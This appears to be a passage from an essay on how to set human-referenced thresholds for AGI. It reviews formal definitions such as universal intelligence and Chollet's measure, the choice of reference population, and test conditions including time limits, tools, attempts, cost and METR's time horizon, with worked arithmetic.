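> P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The agent must score at least θ on a task τ drawn at random from μ, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if θ = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the agent must have at least a 90% chance of scoring 0.7 or more.

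The condition doesn't mention people, but it requires a choice of θ. If Π is the system's score divided by the median adult's score on the same task, and θ is 1, the system must match the median adult on a share 1 − δ of the tasks. This is a fully specified human-referenced threshold, so Majumdar's framework is compatible with a human yardstick.

His relativity theorem states that an agent can qualify under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. He proves it by choosing a task the agent does well and one it does worse, putting all of the first distribution's weight on the better task and all of the second's on the worse one, and setting θ between the two scores. By this reasoning, a chess program has breadth if every task is chess. The theorem defeats any claim of AGI that leaves the tasks unspecified. It doesn't show that an agent would qualify on one sensible sample of office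 work and fail on another, which is what someone setting a threshold would worry about.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can overturn a verdict, but his proof doesn't support this. It adds a task that the agent fails, with weight η, and guarantees a failing verdict only when η is larger than the permitted failure rate δ. Suppose an agent has to succeed on 90% of draws and succeeds on 96%. If the new task gets 1% of the weight, the success rate falls to 0.99 × 96%, or about 95%, and the agent still passes. It fails only when the new task has more than 6.25% of the weight, because 0.9375 × 96% = 90%. Tiny changes can overturn the verdict only for agents that are already close to the required success rate, so testers should report the margin along with the verdict.

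Another theorem shows that no program can correctly decide for every agent, from its code alone, whether it qualifies. A tester with a finite set of tasks and a time limit doesn't need such a program, because they can run the agent on the tasks.

### Russell's paradox

A bolder objection is that human-level intelligence is logically impossible. It borrows from set theory, whose early practitioners assumed that every description picks out a set. In 1901 Bertrand Russell asked about a set whose members are exactly those sets that are not members of themselves. If it is a member of itself, then by its own description it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Mathematicians responded by restricting how people may form sets. Under the axiom of specification, one starts with an existing set A and selects the members that have some property P:

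> {x ∈ A : P(x)}

The objection is that human intelligence resembles the "set of all sets", which set theorists had to give up. People solve problems, think about how they solve them, and then think about that thinking. Each round of reflection adds an ability, so no list of human abilities is ever complete. "Matches humans" would then be as meaningless as division by zero.

This doesn't follow, because self-reference alone produces no contradiction. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. A library catalogue can list itself without contradiction. A contradiction does arise for a catalogue that lists exactly those catalogues that do not list themselves, because it combines self-reference with negation. The definition "an AGI is a system that outperforms every AGI" has the same combination, which is why applying it never gives a stable answer. Thinking about one's own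 thinking involves no such negation. An endless series of reflections isn't contradictory either, just as an endless series of whole numbers isn't.

Human abilities don't form a set of all sets. A finite number of people have lived, and each has done a finite number of things, so the tasks that people had completed by 1 January 2026 form a finite set, although nobody could list them all.

The objection is right that nobody can test a machine against everything people might ever do. Its proposed remedy is also sensible. We can begin with a documented domain, such as knowledge work, and ask how much of it machines can do. But a human yardstick is compatible with this remedy. In a list of 500 office tasks, for example, those that the median adult completes within an hour form a well-defined set.

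### Universal intelligence

An author could avoid all these disputes by leaving people out. The best-known attempt is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They express it in one formula:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

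- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of what has happened so far. It may be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
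- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

Simple environments get more weight because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

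Suppose the measure covers only two environments, a guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10. A chess program that earns 1 at chess and nothing at guessing scores 1 × 1/1024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that earns 0.5 at guessing and nothing at chess scores 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625, which is 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a basic trial-and-error learner above the chess computer Deep Blue.

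Suppose the reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 3 bits and the guessing game 10. The chess program then scores 0.125 and the learner about 0.0005, which reverses their ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can depend on the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015) show how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They consider an environment in which the first action brings either full reward forever or none. If the reference machine gives that environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but someone who knows its first move can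 choose another machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where that move earns nothing. They also prove that for any computable strategy, even doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the highest possible.

These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a rule that identifies a natural one. One could require a machine whose programs translate easily into those of some standard machine, but someone would then have to choose the standard machine, as Leike and Hutter point out. Dropping humans as the yardstick therefore means choosing a computer instead of a group of people, and a policymaker would find the choice of computer much harder to judge.

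Readers who want to know about human work also lose a lot if humans are not the yardstick. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) concede that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Approximations would still favour simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

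A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters. An accountant's job, with its tax rules and clients, would surely take far more to describe, so a machine could learn the whole job with hardly any change in its score. The measure also doesn't provide a human level for comparison. Legg and Hutter could not say how people would score, and wondered whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in processing sensory information.

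### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) starts from the complaint that, with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a system master one task without making it any better at learning the next. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, weaker players had found reliable ways to beat it.

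Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

> value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The result is the average over a chosen scope of tasks, and the full formula also averages over the courses that training might take. Value is how much the assessor cares about the task, and skill is the level that counts as solving it. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, relative to the length of the solution. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

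Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same standard, both with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.2 of experience and the second needs 0.5. Value and skill are equal, so we can leave them out and divide difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. The first system scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, so the first is twice as intelligent by this measure.

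Because it is very hard to quantify everything a system knows at the start, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. Someone then has to decide which priors a test may assume. He chooses Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that credits people with innate assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry, though he admits that psychologists have not settled the list. The choice matters greatly for a language model, which has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Some of what it learned from that text is an unfair advantage on a test limited to Core Knowledge, but is allowed on a test that assumes knowledge of language.

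Chollet drops the human level from his formula but still calls a human frame of reference "necessary", because human-relevant tasks are the only scope that researchers can currently assess meaningfully. He also regards human intelligence as specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. As in the foot argument, his use of people isn't circular, because psychologists can study what infants know without first defining intelligence.

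Chollet's measure is less suited to questions about work, because employers pay for skill however the worker acquired it. A system that can already do the accounts has little left to learn, so it scores poorly by his formula, but a firm would still use it. The definition can also be disputed as an account of intelligence. The similarly titled dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

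*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models' scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzle benchmark and the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models with higher ARC scores did not reliably rank higher on LMArena. This is only indirect evidence against the definition, because an ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, not a value calculated from the formula.

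### When to keep the human comparison

Dhar and colleagues would give up the concept of intelligence and measure generality as a model's average score across a distribution of tasks. This is easy to compute once someone has chosen the tasks and their weights. They imagine engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. Suppose one robot scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three games, and another scores 0.6 on each. With equal weights, the first robot scores higher, 0.63 to 0.60. If polo has half the weight and the other games a quarter each, the second scores higher, 0.60 to 0.50.

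Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, but an author still has to decide what the sample should represent. If it should represent the work that people do, the definition again depends on humans, through its choice of tasks. We also can't tell from an average score of 0.6 alone whether a system does that work better or worse than the people who do it now.

The choice of yardstick should therefore depend on what the threshold is for. To find out whether machines could replace, compete with or advise a group of people, a tester needs scores from that group. A laboratory comparing learning methods does not need such scores, and something like Chollet's measure may suit it better.

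Other questions call for a criterion-referenced standard. Passengers on an automated aircraft want to know how often it lands safely. Learning that it outperforms the median adult would not reassure them, because the median adult cannot land a plane. Comparing it with licensed pilots would be more informative, but a regulator might still reasonably demand a fixed accident rate that no human pilot has achieved.

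## Choosing the reference population

An author who keeps the human comparison has to decide which humans to compare AI with. The table lists eight populations that come up often in definitions of AGI, roughly from the easiest standard to the hardest.

| Population | Question the comparison answers | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world population | How does the system compare with humanity as it is? | nobody |
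| Adults, at the median | Can it do what an ordinary grown-up does? | children |
| Adults with upper secondary education | Can it do what people who finished school do? | adults who left school earlier |
| Well-educated adults | Does it have the abilities that a good education usually gives? | an unstated share of adults |
| Trained practitioners | Can it do a particular job? | everyone outside the occupation |
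| Top experts | Can it match the leaders of a field? | most of the field |
| The best living person | Can it break the human record? | all but one person per task |
| All humans combined | Can it do everything that people can do between them? | nobody, but no individual could pass |

The order assumes that education or practice helps with the task, but graduates may be no better than other adults at recognising a familiar voice, for example.

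### From everybody to the well-educated

Few human baselines come close to representing the world's population. Romero and colleagues point out that many rely on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and that even the big international school tests underrepresent how much education varies. They want to know how likely a person drawn at random from today's world population would be to answer a question correctly. That population includes people with little schooling, people who have forgotten what they learned and people whose abilities have declined with age or illness. Nobody has tested such a sample, so the researchers estimate the probability.

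The median is a poor threshold for a group as broad as the world population. If only 40% of people can do a task at all, the median score is zero, and any success beats it. The world population is more useful for stating how rare an ability is, as in "one person in a thousand can do this".

Restricting the group to adults doesn't remove the problem, since most adults have never learned to audit a company or fly a plane. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" avoids it by counting only the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. In his proposed test, as described by The Decoder, the system has to pass all of those tasks, and then teams with full access to its details have to search for months without finding a weakness. Another solution is to give the adults a fixed amount of training, such as a month, before testing them. The baseline then measures what ordinary people could learn to do,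 which may be a fairer comparison for a system that has itself been trained extensively.

The "well-educated adult" in *A Definition of AGI* is harder to define. The minimum for "well-educated" could be a school-leaving certificate or a master's degree, and testers who recruited by these two standards would get different baselines. Aguilera Briones nevertheless rates this reference class as precisely specified, partly because the definition draws on human tests with established population norms.

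*A Definition of AGI* describes its subject as human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI". It specifies that this means abilities well-educated people often have, not a "superhuman aggregate" of everything they know between them. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain when writing questions. The paper's sample questions on general knowledge ask for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Suppose 60% of well-educated adults can answer each of these, and that knowing one answer is unrelated to knowing another. Then only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) can answer all three. If a list is long, almost nobody may know everything on it, even if educated people often know each item.

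People can agree on a reference population and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. The claim of AGI that Aguilera Briones tested and *A Definition of AGI* both refer to a well-educated adult. But *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, and the systems claimed to be AGI did not.

### DeepMind's sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in March 2026, set out in more detail how to compare a system with a population. They start from ten cognitive faculties, which they take from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science:

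- **Perception:** extracting and processing sensory information.
- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements and computer actions.
- **Attention:** focusing on particular stimuli, thoughts or demands.
- **Learning:** acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions by logical principles.
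- **Metacognition:** knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, inhibiting impulses and switching flexibly between ways of thinking.
- **Problem solving:** finding effective solutions to problems in particular domains.
- **Social cognition:** interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on several of the other eight. Burnell and colleagues are interested in what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

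Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out (developers keep them private), because a system's scores are weak evidence of general intelligence if it has already seen the answers. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, and others should test the limits of human ability. The format should also vary, because quirks of a single format can raise or lower both human and machine scores.

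A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues propose sampling a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. They want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They also want to know how systems will cope with real-world situations, which call for knowledge and abilities that people typically develop fully only in adulthood and hone through formal education.

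The two aims conflict to some extent, because a schooling requirement excludes some adults. Suppose that 30% of adults did not finish upper secondary school. If they all scored below everyone else, the median of the remaining 70% would be at the 65th percentile of all adults (30 + 35). If schooling made no difference to scores, that median would be at the 50th percentile. The true position is probably between the two and varies by faculty, since schooling presumably affects knowledge of history more than the ability to judge where a sound is coming from. A "demographically representative" sample also has to represent a particular country or region. Countries differ in how many people finish school, so a representative sample of Norwegians would not represent Indians.

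Burnell and colleagues describe three example profiles:

1. A system scores below the sample's median on at least one faculty. It has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real-world contexts.
2. A system scores above the median on all ten. It matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample and will probably do well in many real-world contexts.
3. A system reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. It can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range, but this calls for further scrutiny, since no practical sample is likely to include everything people can do.

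The second profile is more demanding than it sounds, since few people are above the median on everything. All three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues did not profile a real one. They found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they added executive functions to this list and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five abilities.

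### From "a human" to "any human"

Many definitions start from what "a human" can do but then require what "any human" can do, which can turn an ordinary standard into one that nobody meets.

Suppose a test battery has ten tasks. Ana can do tasks 1 to 6, Ben can do 3 to 8, and Chloe can do 5 to 10. Tasks 5 and 6 are the only ones all three can do, but at least one of them can do each of the ten. "Whatever any human can do" could mean the two tasks that everybody can do or the ten that somebody can do, and authors who want a demanding standard usually mean the ten. Ben would not meet that standard, so a system with exactly his abilities would not meet it either.

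In logical terms, the order of the quantifiers has changed:

One definition of AGI requires that there is a person such that the system can do every task that person can do. Another requires that the system can do every task that at least one person can do.

A system can satisfy the first condition by matching one individual, but to satisfy the second it has to match the best mathematician at mathematics and the best translator at translation. The second condition also becomes harder as the population grows, because adding people can add tasks to the list but can't remove any. If one person in 1,000 can do some task, a random group of 1,000 people has a 63% chance of including someone who can do it, and a group of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

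The reference population also shifts between a definition and its test. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis takes AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test" is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Passing would be impressive evidence of ability, but if passing is required, practically everyone who has ever lived falls short of human-level cognition.

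Benchmark designers can also make the opposite mistake and credit humans in general with what a few people did. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark's puzzle environments. Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the designers considered it for inclusion if at least two of them solved it completely. If exactly two had solved each one, the average participant would have solved 20% of the environments they tried, and "humans can solve 100%" would still have been true. Participants did better than that, since six or more solved many of the environments, but 100% is not a typical person's score. The 100% figure therefore doesn't show whether a machine that solved half of the environments did better or worse than the average participant.

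The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition has the same ambiguity, but it is less severe because the definition is based on what people can learn. Ben can't do task 1 today, but he might be able to learn it from Ana.

### Should most people pass?

Critics of this slide complain that almost no human could meet many supposedly human-level standards. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes most of them has presumably picked out something else. The critics add that the label misleads the public. People relax when they hear that AI is nowhere near human level, but the level in question is one that hardly any human reaches. On this view, a system that equals the best people at everything deserves another name, such as superintelligence.

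There is still a good case for requiring expert-level ability. Much of the work that makes advanced AI seem promising or dangerous, such as inventing new technology, is beyond most people. A system as capable as the median adult might change the labour market without being able to do any of that work. The median adult also cannot serve as a standard for skilled occupations such as flying, because most adults cannot do them.

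These arguments concern different decisions, and they conflict only when both sides insist on the same label. Most people should pass a test for general intelligence, because otherwise the definition excludes the best examples we have of it. To decide whether a system can replace surgeons, we should compare it with surgeons, even though most people would fail that test. The author can call this threshold "median surgeon level" instead of "human level".

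Combining expert standards needs more care, because a system that matches the median surgeon at surgery, the median lawyer at law, and so on through every occupation can do more than any individual. An author who uses this combined standard is asking about the economy as a whole and should say so.

### Selecting skilled people

A threshold based on practitioners or experts needs a rule for deciding who counts as one. The examiner must be able to apply this rule before anyone takes the test, to avoid the circularity that can arise with "skilled adults". Licences, years of practice and separate tests all meet this condition, but they select different people.

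Requiring a licence limits the reference population to people who once met a profession's minimum standard in a particular place. A licence is quick to verify and suits regulated work such as medicine or aviation. It doesn't show how far someone exceeds the minimum or whether they have kept up their skills, and most occupations have no licence.

Academic degrees work in a similar way. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks people and AI models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, describes its human baseline as expert-level. Of the people in that baseline, 74.4% had doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had bachelor's degrees. The organisers also matched each person's specialism to the questions. This matters because an expert may do little better than a layperson just outside their own field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical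 and biological capabilities, includes an illustrative report in which microbiologists average 71.2% on one topic and 58.3% on another. A model that scored 65% on both would be below expert level on the first topic and above it on the second.

Requiring years of practice selects people who stayed in an occupation. Many of them will be good at it, but some will only be persistent, and a brilliant newcomer won't qualify. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, combined this criterion with education. It recruited people with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or with equivalent industry experience. It also required at least a year of molecular biology or cloning experience and two years of programming in Python, and checked résumés. The Python requirement probably suited the tasks, but it left out many capable biologists, so the baseline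 represents only biologists who can program.

A separate test selects for demonstrated ability. *Xpertbench* (2026) used one to choose the experts who wrote its tasks. Candidates needed at least three years of practical experience, and then had to pass an examination in their field and complete a trial assignment. The same procedure could select people for a human baseline.

The more closely such a test resembles the task battery, the higher it pushes the standard. Suppose that applicants' scores on the battery follow a bell curve, and the examiner keeps the half who did best on a separate test. The average battery score of the people selected then depends on the correlation between the two tests:

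| Correlation between the tests | Average score of those selected, as a percentile of all applicants |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50th |
| 0.5 | 66th |
| 1 | 79th |

A separate test that has zero correlation with the battery doesn't help the examiner predict who will do well, while using one that correlates perfectly is equivalent to selecting people by their battery scores. Both the test and the pass mark affect the threshold, so an author should specify them in advance.

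### The best of a small sample

Some testers recruit a few people and use the best result as the standard, so they don't have to define a top expert. The height of that standard depends mainly on how many people they recruit.

Suppose a tester draws n people at random from a population and records the best score. Now draw one more person. Each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to be the best of the whole group, ignoring ties, so the newcomer has a 1 in n + 1 chance of beating the earlier record. The record-holder therefore outperforms a random member of the population with probability:

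> n ÷ (n + 1)

This is the expected percentile of the best of n people. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the top 10% is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| People sampled | Expected percentile of the best | Chance that the best is in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 10% |
| 2 | 67th | 19% |
| 3 | 75th | 27% |
| 10 | 91st | 65% |
| 100 | 99th | over 99.9% |

The expected percentile is an average over many possible samples, and small samples vary widely. The better of two people falls between the 22nd and the 97th percentile in 90% of samples. For the best of ten people, that range narrows to the 74th through the 99th. A tester who wants a 95% chance of including someone from the top 1% needs 299 people.

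Two people took part in the first human check of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the ARC benchmark. They scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). This showed that people could solve the puzzles, but not what people usually score. *ARC-AGI-2* associates scores above 97% with the higher end of the intelligence distribution.

More generally, the person who comes kth out of n has an expected percentile of (n + 1 − k) ÷ (n + 1). For each level of an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle environment, the ARC Prize Foundation ranks the people who finished by how few actions they took, and uses the upper median as its human baseline. With four or five finishers, that is the person in third place.

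The baseline is the upper median among the people who finish a level, so it represents a stronger performer on hard levels than on easy ones. If all ten participants finish, the upper median is sixth place, which has an expected percentile of 5 ÷ 11, or the 45th. If five finish, it is third place, at 8 ÷ 11, or the 73rd. If only two finish, it is second place, at 9 ÷ 11, or the 82nd. The population is also narrower than "humans", since the participants were members of the public who could attend a 90-minute session in San Francisco.

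"Better than the best person we tested" is a poor threshold for the same reason. A laboratory that tests 100 people sets its standard at about the 99th percentile, and one that tests 1,000 sets it at about the 99.9th. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to reach the sample's maximum on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Naming a percentile avoids much of these problems, because a larger sample then makes the standard more precise without raising it.

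### The experts in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the best of a few experts as the reference for judging whether AI models have good taste in experiments, meaning the ability to design experiments on a given research problem and draw the right conclusions from the results. The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The person or model being tested chooses the experiments, and the same AI coding agent runs them for everyone, with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

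Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task and three on average, and took the best attempt at each task as the expert baseline. They calculated how much computing time the models and the experts needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the baseline. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was very probably ahead. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals included 1, the value that would mean a tie.

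If the experts were a random sample of qualified researchers, the best of two would on average be at the 67th percentile and the best of three at the 75th. Opus 5.5 would then have beaten a good expert on the typical task, but not necessarily a top one. Another expert would have a one-in-four chance of beating the best of three, so adding one to each of the eight tasks would raise the baseline on about two of them and could not lower it on any.

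The experts were not a random sample, however. They had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Their employers had already selected them, which probably places them well above the average AI researcher. They also had to be available for a long assignment (a median of 67 hours' work), which may have excluded some of the strongest people in the field. The percentiles of 67 and 75 therefore apply only to the pool of people who might have been recruited this way, and nobody knows how that pool compares with AI researchers as a whole.

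Other features of the comparison made it harder for the models. Different people set the baseline on different tasks, so it represents a composite researcher who matches the best of the group on every task. When Jaffe and Sherburn measure computing time, they use the smallest amount that any expert needed to reach each score, so even the baseline for a single task can combine several people. Each model's result, by contrast, is an average over its attempts at a task, generally six. A comparison with the median expert would probably have given the models higher multipliers, but it would have tested something different, whether a laboratory would do better with the model than with a typical expert from the same pool.

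## Fixing the conditions and the date of the comparison

The experts Jaffe and Sherburn tested had up to 40 hours of computing time for each task. With four hours, they would presumably have scored lower despite being just as skilled. People have no single level of performance that holds under all conditions, so choosing a reference population is not enough to fix a human level.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how large the effect can be. They took 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and varied how people saw the pictures. The table shows the average accuracy of the 100 people who took the main test online.

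| How long the picture stayed up | When people saw the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | after the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | before and after | 68.7% |
| as long as they liked | after the picture | 75.8% |
| as long as they liked | before and after | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people who had an 80-millisecond glimpse, but only six beat those who knew the question in advance and had unlimited time. Such a short glimpse isn't a fair test of human ability, so this contrast is extreme. But even people with unlimited time scored 5.2 points higher when they knew the question in advance, and a tester could easily overlook that condition.

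### Time, tools, practice, pay, attempts and cost

The time limit on a task can determine whether people or machines score higher. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems in a benchmark called RE-Bench. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Current agents would do far better, but an author defining AGI still has to choose a limit. A short limit suits work with deadlines, such as directing aircraft, while a generous one shows what people can do at all and prevents a machine from winning merely because it writes faster.

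Taking tools away isolates an ability. A set of tax problems is largely a test of arithmetic for people without a calculator, but closer to a test of accounting for people with a spreadsheet. A threshold for mental abilities should therefore restrict tools strictly, while a threshold for jobs should allow whatever tools the job allows. The machine's tools matter as much as the person's. If a model can search the web and the people can't, its lead may come from the search engine.

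Practice is easy to forget, but people lose points when a test's format is unfamiliar. Evaluators usually spare AI models this handicap. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff adjust the software around a model on a small set of development tasks before the real test. People should get practice questions for the same reason. The case for allowing no practice is strongest when the test measures how well someone copes with something new, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

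Bored or badly paid participants make less effort, which lowers the human baseline and makes the machine look better than it is. Bonuses for high scores bring the baseline closer to the best that people can do. Ordinary wages without bonuses may be more realistic for a threshold about replacing workers, since employers get everyday effort rather than the effort people put into an exam.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a person solves a certain kind of problem on 40% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is:

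> 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

If the machine gets five attempts and the person gets one, a machine with exactly the same skill can look more than twice as good. Extra attempts are reasonable when someone can easily recognise a right answer, such as when a program either passes its tests or fails, but they are hard to justify for surgery.

Definitions of AGI often omit cost. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) asks whether a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level", and distinguishes human-level at any cost from human-level at human cost. Someone worried about a dangerous ability should ignore cost, or set a very high limit, because a government might pay the price and it will probably fall. Someone forecasting the labour market should use human cost, because few firms will switch if an analyst's report costs $300 and an equally good one from a machine costs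 $3,000.

AI Impacts also quotes a definition from the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI experts, under which "unaided machines" must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This rules out human help for the machines but leaves open whether the workers may have help from machines, a question that mattered less in 2016 than it does now.

### When the human may use AI

Suppose a person scores 60 on a task battery when working alone, a system scores 80, and the person scores 85 with the system's help. The system does better than the person working alone but worse than the person using it. If the person instead often overrode the system's correct answers and scored only 75 with its help, the system would do better than the person in both conditions.

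"Better than a human who has access to the system" therefore means that human involvement makes the results worse. A hospital might want to know this before asking doctors to review a system's diagnoses, but it is a strange meaning for "human-level". People who handed in the system's answers would tie with it, however good or bad it was, and if they also corrected a few of its mistakes, they would beat it.

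Still, there is a good argument for allowing some AI tools. Morris and colleagues give the example of judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough for public roads. A person with driver assistance may be the more informative baseline, because that is the realistic alternative to the car. They would not use a person driving without any modern safety technology. They suggest that the choice of baseline may depend on the task.

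The example works partly because the driver's assistance is not the self-driving system under test, and partly because it concerns a decision about replacement, which depends on the realistic alternative. A threshold meant to track AI capabilities over time has a different problem, because better AI tools also raise the human score. Suppose that a system improves from 62 to 80 in two years, while people with the latest tools improve from 65 to 85. The system has gained 18 points but is now five points behind people instead of three. An author who relied on this comparison to detect growing capabilities would miss the gain.

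It is usually safest to measure people without AI, and to add a second baseline with AI tools if the threshold concerns replacement. The author should list those tools by name and version and exclude the system under test. A ban on AI also needs enforcement, because participants working from home can consult a chatbot unobserved, and even an ordinary web search may now return an AI-written answer.

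### METR's time horizon

METR uses human working time as the unit of measurement instead of a limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

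METR first pays people to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempt a task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one, two and four hours give two hours. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve:

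> ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects how capable the system is, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in hours, α is 1.8 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2³ = 8 hours. The same system reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 1.6 hours, so anyone who quotes a horizon should give the success rate with it.

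The people METR times are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they know little about each project when they start the task. METR warns that they therefore probably take longer than a professional would need for equivalent work in their own job, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. If staff who know a project worked five times as fast as outsiders, a two-hour horizon would correspond to only 24 minutes of their time.

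Figures from inside AI companies suggest a large difference between test tasks and everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the horizons at 80% reliability that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work with METR-style estimates for comparable models. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, but METR did not measure them. Naam extrapolated them from another index of AI capabilities. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, though the staff's familiarity with their own projects may also contribute.

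The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

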